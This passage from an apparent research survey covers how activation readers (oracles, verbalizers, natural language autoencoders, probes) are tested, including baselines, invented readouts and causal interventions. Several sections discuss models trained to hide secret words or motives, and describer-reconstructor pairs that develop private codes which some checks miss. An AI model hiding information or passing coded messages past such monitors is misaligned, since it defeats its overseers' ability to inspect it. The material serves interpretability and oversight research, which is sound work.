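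The oracle is itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts. It detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 that read the conversation as text also detected it in 5 of 9, and on two of the subjects it gave more detail about what the model was leaving out. These results give no sign that activations helped the oracle, though nine answers are too few to show that activations made it worse.

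The researchers suggest that training the oracle to answer all kinds of questions about hidden information had partly removed its own censorship. If they had tested it only with activations, its answers would have looked like facts extracted from the subject model. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a test without activations.

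### Privileged information

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked the same question about earlier verbalizers. They call information privileged if we can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and a reader trained on the LatentQA data, with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B as both subject and reader.

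The first test used facts that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. The baseline was the same language model given the input text but no activations. For Llama, the trained reader and the baseline both averaged 64% across six types of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral, the trained reader averaged 61%, the baseline 68% and Patchscopes 27%. A model can therefore score well on these questions without access to the activations.

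They then ran the fairer test of text inversion described above. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, applied it to activations from layer 15 of Llama, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstructions.

| Type of fact | Reader trained on LatentQA | Answering from recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% |
| Food's country of origin | 45% | 59% |
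| Athlete's position | 66% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 42% |

Both columns average about 64%, so the recovered text could account for the trained reader's overall score, though the reader did better on athletes. These figures use activations from every input token. Recovering text from a single activation worked less well and reached Patchscopes' score on only about half of the tasks. Text inversion is therefore a more serious concern for readers that get many activations, and these readers also tend to hallucinate less.

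### Facts that only one of the two models knows

If the subject model has learned a fact that the reader has not, the reader can only get it from the activations. Li and colleagues created this situation with PersonaQA, a set of invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on. They trained the subject model on these facts, then gave it prompts containing a person's name and had the reader answer questions from the activations.

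In the first version, the people's attributes fitted stereotypes about their names, so a name could suggest a country. The reader trained on LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a model on the shuffled facts. The reader's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Its 72% accuracy had apparently come largely from its own associations with the names.

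In a third version, both the people and the attributes were made up, and every reader scored zero. This test is especially hard because a reader would have to produce an invented word that was new to it. The failure on shuffled facts is more informative, because none of the possible answers in that test were new to the reader.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a reader trained on the invented facts and a subject model that had not been trained on them. A faithful reader should have scored no better than chance, but the LatentQA reader averaged 27% over the six attributes and Patchscopes 37%. The activations contained the person's name, and the reader supplied the attributes from its own training. The Dallas example has the same problem, but here we know that the subject model could not have taken the hidden step.

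All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers that had less varied training than activation oracles. They show that a correct answer can come from the reader alone, but not how often this happens with newer readers.

### Probes can use the wrong signal too

A trained probe contains no facts about geography or invented people, but it can still get the right answer for the wrong reason. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given documents to use in its answer, and many hallucination probes are meant to detect when those documents don't support the answer. A probe that actually measures support should need the documents, or at least activations from a model that was given them.

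Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested this by removing parts of the input. They ran the model on the answer alone, on the question and answer, and on the question, documents and answer, and trained probes on the activations from each. On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe with the full input reached an AUPRC of 0.97. AUPRC measures how well a detector finds positive cases without false alarms, and its chance level is the share of cases that are positive. The answer-only probe achieved 80.6% of the full-input probe's gain over chance. If half the answers were hallucinated, for instance, it would score about 0.88.

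The probe could therefore achieve most of its performance without the documents, presumably because true and false answers are worded differently. The effect was even stronger when another language model had written the false answers on request, but much weaker on TruthfulQA, whose short answers were written by people. Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and scrambled the answers, and concluded that the signal came from the answers' natural wording rather than a simple leak in the procedure.

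RAGTruth, a widely used collection of hallucinations labelled by people, allows an even simpler shortcut, which is to guess from the type of task. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the structured-data task, compared with 52% and 46% on the other two. They built a classifier that labels every structured-data response as a hallucination and every other response as free of hallucination. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the two versions of ReDeEP, the best published detector.

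Within each task, where recognising the task doesn't help, the first version of ReDeEP had AUCs of 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations, so any detector that used them could have relied on recognising the task. Simple linear probes for hallucination did a little better within tasks, at 0.64 to 0.69, so they may have picked up a real signal of hallucination. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained them on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions, their AUC fell to 0.51.

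Because the most common label varies by task, a frequency baseline has to use each task's most common label, not the most common label overall. The same applies to intermediate variables. If most test questions that mention a river have Texas as their intermediate value, a probe may learn to detect rivers instead of Texas.

Another baseline is a probe trained on a different model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains hallucination probes on a model that reads the response but did not write it. This is practical when the activations of the model that wrote the response are unavailable. It is also a useful comparison, because such a probe can detect only what is available from the text. If a probe on the model that wrote the response does no better, there is little reason to say that it reads something specific to that model.

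### The reply from the verbalizers' developers

The strongest evidence that verbalizers can do more than recover text comes from tests on facts the text does not contain. In the test with invented people described in the section on verbalizers, Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the attributes, so stereotypes could not help. Their oracles were still right about 14% to 35% of the time, depending on the subject model.

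They argue that the low figures partly reflect the subject models, which answered over 80% of direct questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. The facts may therefore not have been firmly encoded. In a related test by Li and colleagues, linear probes reached only about 25%. Karvonen and colleagues compare their oracles with untrained readers, but training might also improve an oracle's guesses about what people like to eat. A better baseline would be the same trained oracle given activations for a different person.

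*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It runs the same text through three copies of a model, each trained to hide a different secret word. The verbalizer, trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each copy. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time.

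Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an autoencoder revealed a model's hidden motive, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it. The answer could still have come from the autoencoder's own weights, which already held the relevant facts because the autoencoder was built from the model under investigation. They acknowledge this, and describe the training as bringing out the model's latent knowledge. They also say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether descriptions are informative, so they use the tests only to compare autoencoders with each other.

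They also offer a speculative argument for single-activation readers. A language model given the whole text can combine clues that the subject model never combined, while an autoencoder gets only one activation and so has less to reason from. This is plausible for a long transcript, but much less so for a short sum, where one activation could hold every digit.

The evidence is mixed on tasks where the text is available. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle and a copy of Qwen3-8B that had read the full text why the model was about to backtrack. The oracle did worse than the copy when given a single activation, about as well with activations from 20 tokens, and better with activations from 50. So an oracle can beat a strong text-only baseline, at least on a question about what the model will do next.

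Facts that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject, even from the first few tokens of unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by making ordinary conversation 90% of the training data for two of their groups of secret-keeping models. But a secret word is the same every time the model runs, so it can still leave a constant trace, unlike the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2, which exists only for that calculation.

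These results refute the claim that verbalizers can only recover text, but a readout of "7" or "Texas" could still come from text inversion, because those values follow from the text. Li and colleagues suggest testing on inputs to which the subject model and the reader would give different answers. For arithmetic, these could be questions the subject model gets wrong, as when it seems to have computed 8 for 3 + 4. If the reader then returns "8" when given the activation but "7" when given the text, text inversion and the reader's own arithmetic are both unlikely explanations. A reader that began as a copy of the subject model is a poor choice for this test because it will tend to make the same mistakes.

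## Readouts that are invented, and how to catch them

A reader sometimes returns a specific statement that it has simply made up. Given the activation at the equals sign of "(3 + 4) × 2 =", a verbalizer might write that the model is adding 5 and 8. A hallucinated readout is a specific statement that the activation does not support. Whether the statement is true is a separate question, as these invented cases show:

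| Readout | What the activation holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is adding 5 and 8" | 3, 4 and 7 | Hallucinated |
| "The sum is 7" | Only that this is arithmetic | Correct guess |
| "The sum is 8" | 8, because the model added wrongly | Accurate, although 3 + 4 is 7 |
| "The model has 6 and 8" | 6 and 8, because the model multiplied first | Accurate, although the grader expected 7 |
| "The model is working with numbers" | 7 | Vague |

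A correct guess also fits the definition of a hallucination, but it raises the reader's score, so only baselines can reveal it. A grader who marks the readouts in the third and fourth rows as wrong will overestimate how much the reader invents.

Nobody can list everything an activation holds, so researchers usually check readouts against the text the subject model was processing. This check is imperfect because the model may also represent things the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a readout from their autoencoder that listed the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as mentioned in a passage about Korean historical records. The passage didn't mention it, but this is the Korean name for the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, so the model may well have represented it as a related fact.

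### Why readers invent things

Training that rewards guessing is one cause of invented readouts. As we saw, some of the questions used to train activation oracles probably have no answer in the activation. Autoencoders start with a similar problem. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that their warm-start summaries in practice describe the text. If a summary includes a name that the activation no longer contains, the describer learns to write a name anyway.

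It is unclear whether the later reinforcement learning makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims for Claude stayed roughly flat during this stage, but the share of true claims fell sharply in the smaller Qwen experiment described earlier.

A question can also prompt an oracle to invent an answer. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and hallucinate confidently when pressed to be specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, and it invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. They find such answers harder to interpret than an autoencoder's errors because the oracle can make up a story based on the question.

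A third cause is that activations lose detail. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used linear probes to measure how much information about the input Qwen2.5-7B keeps at a single position. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. Averaging the activations over many positions raised the topic figure to about 50%. A transformer doesn't need to copy every name forward, because later layers can look names up at their original positions. A reader that has learned to write names but receives only one activation must therefore invent any that the activation lacks.

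Finally, the reader may not match the subject model. In Dingeto's small models, probes fell almost to chance after the subject model had trained for another 1,500 steps. The information was still there, since a matrix and a constant vector, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations from the two versions, restored the probes' accuracy. A probe that fails this way gets a low score on labelled data, but a verbalizer may still write fluent sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

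An oracle can also fail when it is closely matched to its subject model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. Its experiments use subject models that hide a secret word. The main finding, according to the paper's forum version, is that an oracle trained on top of such a model very rarely recovers that model's own word. Presumably the oracle inherits some of the training that taught the subject model not to say it. If the oracle must still name a word, it will then name a wrong one.

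### Changing one claim at a time

An autoencoder seems to offer a built-in check, because a statement that the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation should reflect something in that activation. Dingeto tested this on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text.

The audit first scores a whole description z by how closely its reconstruction ĥ matches the activation h:

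r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changes one specific claim c to a false alternative, for example "Texas" to "Ohio", and leaves the rest alone. The claim's grounding is the resulting drop:

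Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the shares were 4.2% and 1.6%. The result depends on editing only the claim itself. When a different language model made the edits, it often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large.

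Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

An ungrounded claim is not necessarily false, so the audit also compared claims with the source text. In a random sample of descriptions, about 75% of the claims were false. For 316 false claims, the correct value was a single token, and Dingeto looked for that token in the subject model's activations. At the layer the autoencoder reads, the token was in the logit lens's top 50 in 0.6% of cases and in a linear probe's top 50 in 4.7%. Six layers later, the figures were 10.1% and 6.0%, and they were no higher at any other layer tested. Neither method found most of these details at any of those layers, so the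 describer could not easily have reported them. A method that can use nonlinear information might find more.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6 27B, seems to contradict the audit. A language model judged about 90% of this autoencoder's specific claims to be unsupported by the text. Yet replacing every name, number and quotation in a description with another of the same kind cut 0.219 from the fraction of variance explained, while rewriting the topics and style cut only 0.072. The reconstructor therefore relied heavily on details that were mostly false.

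Both results can be true. If a description mentions Bing Maps, Redmond and Microsoft, changing one name leaves two that still suggest the same company, so the reconstruction barely changes. Changing all three gives the whole description a different subject. In one of the post's examples, Bing Maps became Stripe and Redmond became Austin, and the reconstruction got much worse. A false name can carry true information about the topic, and a test that changes one claim at a time will miss this.

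Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of changing them. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy within individual texts, so they consider the test only a weak check on any one claim.

### When a false word carries real information

A false claim can also pass the test. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so every correct value was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction still scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, so the reconstructor depended on that false word.

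The describer and reconstructor had apparently developed a private code, like the imagined swap of Texas and Oklahoma. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A second reconstructor, trained separately, made it possible to detect them. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the coded words counted as grounded, but with the second only 8% to 23% did. True claims counted as grounded with both.

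Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little evidence of any. Those tests can detect information in the exact wording or order of a description. An independent reconstructor is the better test for a code of this kind, which paraphrase and translation would miss because the word "market" keeps its meaning in French.

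The forum post reports an attempt to fix the describer by adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of the describer's names and numbers that appeared in the text rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, with no loss of reconstruction quality. But this reward is a poor fit for intermediate variables. On the Dallas question, it would count "Texas" as an error because the word is not in the text.

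### Training the subject model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy leaves the reader alone and changes the subject model. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the model's layers during training. Each must predict a chosen fact from the activation, such as which place the story has mentioned. The total loss is

L = L(next token) + w × L(chosen facts)

where w sets the weight of the second task. The model therefore learns to keep these facts in a form that a linear probe can read. To check this, Dingeto fits new probes afterwards and ignores the ones used in training, since the model could have adapted to those in particular.

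In the template stories, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new autoencoders stated them correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, where the chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had occurred recently. New probes detected these facts with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and the model still predicted text almost as well. But only 44% of the words that an autoencoder reported had actually occurred, up from 6%. Probing the activation was still more reliable than reading the autoencoder's description.

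A probe can therefore check the description. The probe's scores separated true from false claims about the chosen words with an AUC of 0.965 with RECAP and 0.823 without it. Dingeto also simulated someone inserting a lie into a description while keeping its reconstruction score as high as possible. With RECAP, the probe still detected these lies with an AUC of 0.952, but on the ordinary model it did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for common words outside the chosen 64.

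RECAP changes the model being studied. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary model computes 7 on its way to 14. If we train it to keep the sum readable and then find a 7, we have learned only that the training worked. The original model may have multiplied first and never computed 7. Dingeto acknowledges that RECAP cannot be added to a finished model without further training, and that a fact it makes readable may have almost no effect on what the model does.

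The objection is weaker if the developer will deploy the retrained model, because that is the model that needs monitoring. But the developer still has to choose the facts in advance and maintain the training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the extra predictors, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved most of the gain.

### Recovering the text before answering

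*Faithful Activation Verbalization* tries to prevent invented readouts by splitting the process into two steps. First, an inverter receives one activation, taken from the last token of a text of at most 64 tokens, and tries to reconstruct that text without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions using only the recovered text, which a person can inspect.

The researchers first train the inverter to reproduce the source text. They then sample eight attempts per activation and train it to prefer the better ones. An attempt scores well if the second model can use it to answer questions about the general meaning and the details, and if its names and numbers match those in the source.

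On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best version scored 0.624 out of 1 over both kinds of question, compared with 0.423 for an activation oracle and 0.492 for the strongest competitor. The same inverter had scored 0.389 before the second round of training. These scores call for some caution, because the language model that graded the answers had also supplied the rewards. The recovered texts also became repetitive, and in 37% of them at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats.

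Another test used one-sentence summaries of patients' notes and a different grader for the open-ended answers. The method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three readers trained to answer questions directly. It gave the right name in 3%, compared with 1% to 9% for the others. It was right about the patient's sex 70% of the time, no better than a language model given no text, although the inverter had reached 96% before the second round of training. So the method mostly leaves out details that the other readers invent, but it can also lose details that the activation holds.

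A more serious limitation for intermediate variables is that the method is designed to invert text. A perfect inverter would turn the activation at the equals sign back into "(3 + 4) × 2 =", and the second model would add 3 and 4 itself. The reward for matching numbers even discourages the inverter from writing the 7, because a number that is absent from the source lowers the score. All the evaluation questions concern the source text, so we can't tell from the results whether the method would find a value that was never in it. The method may be most useful here as the text-recovery baseline described earlier.

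### Example texts that the subject model can check

Another approach is to return a text that anyone can test. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* introduces Maximally-Activating Example Metamodels (MAEMs), which receive a vector v and write a text x that should produce a similar vector inside the subject model. The score is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h(t))

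where h(t) is the subject model's activation at token t of the new text. Training rewards the MAEM for a high score. Afterwards, anyone can run the subject model on the text and measure the match, without asking another language model whether a description is plausible.

One MAEM, trained for layer 42 of Qwen 3.6 27B, produced texts with a similarity to new target activations of 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64, measured after subtracting the average activation. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60, and activations reconstructed from an autoencoder's descriptions reached 0.64 to 0.74.

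The researchers also tried the MAEM on the 92 multi-hop prompts described earlier. For a prompt about the state flag showing the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair", it generated a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of a method's eight outputs, or one of a lens's top ten tokens, named the bridge entity. For the last column, a language model judged whether the outputs named the bridge entity, and the researchers subtracted the rate at which it judged that the outputs named another question's entity.

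| Method | Named the bridge entity | Judged, minus false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| MAEM | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| J-lens, eight layers | 41.3% | 45.7% |
| Search of web text | 31.5% | 12.0% |
| J-lens, layer 42 only | 20.7% | 23.9% |

The autoencoder found more bridge entities, with about four times as much text per output. The MAEM's advantage is that each output comes with a test. The test confirms that the text as a whole produces a similar activation, but not that "bear" is the part responsible. A researcher could check this by replacing "bear" with "wolf" and running the subject model again.

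The score is also less reliable for short calculations. At the equals sign of "(3 + 4) × 2 =", the text that best matches the activation is the input itself, which scores a perfect 1 but doesn't contain the intermediate value, 7. A MAEM can therefore pass its own test by text inversion, which means reconstructing the input.

The verbalizer fails completely on some directions. The researchers tested 512 features from a sparse autoencoder, each a direction meant to correspond to one concept. Eight texts activated 89% of the features, but 6.5% were still inactive after 64 texts. Failures were common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables, and very rare for topic features. The researchers suspect that other verbalizers would also do poorly on the same features, because the direction alone may not determine the context in which the feature appears.

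### A procedure for benchmarks

These methods don't remove the need to measure how often a reader invents things. A benchmark can start with items that have no answer. For example, some details in Dingeto's stories come only after the position the autoencoder reads, so the activation cannot contain them. The autoencoder still stated these details and got 102 of 800 right (12.8%), about what blind guessing among the eight possible values would give (12.5%). RECAP did not help, with 94 right. The equivalent for arithmetic is to ask for the sum at the "3".

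Unanswerable items catch a reader that always answers, but not one that has learned to recognise an obviously empty activation and still distorts details when the activation holds part of the answer. Each item also needs to be paired with an answerable one, to expose readers that never answer.

The next step is to ask questions with a false premise, such as "Which number does the model subtract from the sum?" for (3 + 4) × 2. This catches oracles that invent an answer to fit the question. It doesn't catch an oracle that answers "No" by default, which will seem to reject every false premise, so the set needs an equal number of questions with true premises. It also misses an oracle that recovers the input text, which can reject the premise because the text has no minus sign. The step does not apply to autoencoders, which don't take questions.

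As we saw with secret words, repeated sampling catches details that change between attempts but misses mistakes that the reader repeats. In a variant for autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But extra samples may not include a better description. When Dingeto had a separate judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

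Comparing independent readers can catch errors that one reader makes consistently, provided the readers are of different kinds. Dingeto used probes to check an autoencoder's claims about the template stories, and flagged a claim only when a probe gave a different answer with high confidence. All 27 flags were correct, but the autoencoder's output contained 733 false claims about details that came before the position it read. The check missed more than 96% of them, mostly because the probes' confidence was too low to flag a claim.

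Disagreement between two readers is also hard to interpret when both produce free-form text. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle and an autoencoder shared only a minority of their concepts when describing the same activation, but each may have correctly described a different part of it. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compares three ways of finding out whether a model has recognised a test, and gives examples in which each fails differently. It concludes that disagreement among them is informative, but that none should be treated as ground truth for judging the others.

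Last, the benchmark should report the rate of false specifics, which is the share of specific statements that are false. Dividing by all items instead can mislead. In the test on patients' notes, inventions fell from at least 87% of items to 10%, but most of the improvement came from giving fewer names. The method gave a right name in 3% of items and an invented one in 10%, so about 77% of the names it gave were false, compared with 91% to 99% for the other readers. The benchmark should therefore report the number of specific statements per readout next to the rate.

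This rate covers only checkable statements, most of which are about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their figures do not directly measure the accuracy of claims about the model's thinking. A reader might describe texts accurately and still invent the steps of a calculation, so the rate for intermediate variables has to be measured on models whose steps are known.

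## Whether the model uses the variable that was read

Suppose a reader returns "Texas" for "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", and we accept that the model itself worked out the state. The model could still have reached "Austin" without using that value. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs an intervention. We change the value inside the activation, leave everything else unchanged, and let the model finish its run. If the model uses the value, its output should change to what the new value implies.

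In the original definition, the answer is y = g(v, x), where v is the intermediate variable and x is the input. If we change v to v*, a model that uses v should answer g(v*, x). For example, replacing Texas with California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

The prediction has to be this specific because almost any large enough edit changes the output. If the model answers "Paris", the edit may only have damaged the activation, but damage is very unlikely to produce the capital of the state we put in. It is hard to edit the state without changing anything else. Researchers have to decide which directions in the activation represent the state, and most disputes about interventions are about that choice.

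### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In a well-known early demonstration, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists from games of Othello. It received no rules and no picture of the board, but learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on who holds each square. The contents of the 64 squares are intermediate variables because the move list determines them without stating them.

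An MLP probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. The researchers then changed the activation in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, and ran the rest of the model from the edited activation. Judged against the altered board, the model's predicted moves contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so memorized positions from training cannot explain the result.

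Linear probes had done much worse, getting about a fifth of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this to the labels. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let q be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is then pq, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. If the model stores q, a linear probe can read q but not pq. Once they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right about 99% of the time, and adding its directions to the activations or subtracting them changed the model's moves about as reliably as the earlier edits.

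Othello is unusually well suited to this test because its rules specify exactly which moves should be legal after each edit. The Othello model is also small and trained on only one task. In a language model, researchers seldom know all the variables or all the consequences of changing one.

### Swapping concepts along lens directions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the directions of the Jacobian lens both to read concepts and to change them, but *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

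To replace Texas with California, Gurnee and colleagues would take the lens directions for the two words as the columns of a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c gives the amounts of "Texas" and "California" in the activation h, and σ exchanges them. If the amounts were 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5. The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same. The researchers make this swap at every position, over a range of layers.

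The spider-to-ant swap described at the start was one of these. On 50 two-hop questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the answer implied by the new value became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The output "6" is more informative than "ant" would have been, because lens directions are defined by their effect on the output, so a swap that produced "ant" would be unremarkable.

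The lens direction for "spider" may contain a little of "8", in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would bring in some of the "6" directly. The swap could then work even if the model doesn't use the intermediate value. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which the two swaps took effect. The intermediate swap typically worked about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model still had a step to carry out after receiving the new value. This comparison used only successful trials on Sonnet 4.5. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer had more effect than swapping the intermediate value, so the separation between the two may not be as clear in every model.

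A better safeguard is to test the same edit on several questions. If the edit replaces "France" with "China" in the activation, the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. A direction that actually encoded "Beijing" would help only with the capital. Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or it represents them along different directions from the number words. A failed swap of 7 for 8 along lens directions would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model uses the sum.

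The researchers also tested whether the lens directions capture the part of the activation that affects the model's answer. They made a simple probe for each intermediate value by averaging activations from prompts that imply it, then split the probe's direction into the part that lens directions can express and the remainder. The lens part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers held the lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of what the probe read had little effect of its own.

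Whether a model uses a value also depends on the task. In the experiment with Spanish passages, the lens returned "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. After this value was changed to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Similarly, replacing character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the line length the model reported from 46 to 65, and the first letter of that number from F to S, but did not change where the model broke its lines. Researchers who claim that a model uses a value should therefore specify which output depends on it.

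An edit's effect on the output may also be delayed. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a set of directions that encodes the answer to an arithmetic problem, yet replacing that part of the activation with its counterpart from another problem produced the other problem's complete answer in only 3.2% to 6.4% of cases. The edit's influence appeared at the next step of generation, when the model read the altered activations, so a test that looked only at the next token would have missed it.

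### Removing a value

To test whether a model's success depends on a value, we can delete the value instead of replacing it and see whether the model still succeeds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

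Many later studies removed only the first probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They took a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the model needs the variable, and a small loss as evidence that it does not. *Refit the Probe* found that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion does not remove the variable.

In the paper's two-number example, the activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the model uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the activation still contains y. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though the model depends on y.

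The experiments used small transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on three tasks: reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), tracking how a series of moves rearranges three objects (permutation), and reporting how deeply brackets are nested (brackets). After one direction was deleted, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was still right every time.

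The study then repeated the deletion, as amnesic probing does, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in the small models. It compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions, measuring both as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that was lost.

| What the researcher deletes (parity and permutations) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first probe's direction | 0% to 4.9% |
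| All the directions found by repeated probing | 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases |
| The same number of random directions | 0% to 3.9% |

Repeated deletion made variables that had looked irrelevant seem essential. In fine-tuned language models of 130 and 160 million parameters, it lowered performance on the parity task by 89% and 71%, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than 3%. Most of these deletions were incomplete, since a probe could still read the variable better than chance afterwards. The random comparison matters because deleting enough directions does harm even when they are chosen at random. On the bracket task, deleting 32 directions lowered the transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random ones, but deleting 100 random directions lowered it by 59%.

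These results are stronger evidence about the method than about intermediate variables. In all three tasks the probed variable is also the correct output, and the parity and permutation results come mostly from the last layer, where any model must represent what it is about to output. The test also checks only whether a linear probe can read the value, so the value could survive in a form that no linear probe detects. In one trained network, a new probe scored 51.4% after the deletion, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the model still solved the parity task.

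Deleting a variable, even completely, tests a less specific prediction than replacing it. If we delete Texas, the model should do worse on the Dallas question, but we can't predict what it should answer instead, and an edit that damages the activation would also make it do worse. If we replace Texas with California and the model answers "Sacramento", that is therefore better evidence that it uses the variable than a drop in accuracy would be.

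### Values that are readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) ran the experiment described in Belinkov's review, in which probes found a property that was useless for the model's task. They traced much of the probes' success to the pretrained word vectors the models started from. In synthetic tasks, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties that varied at random.

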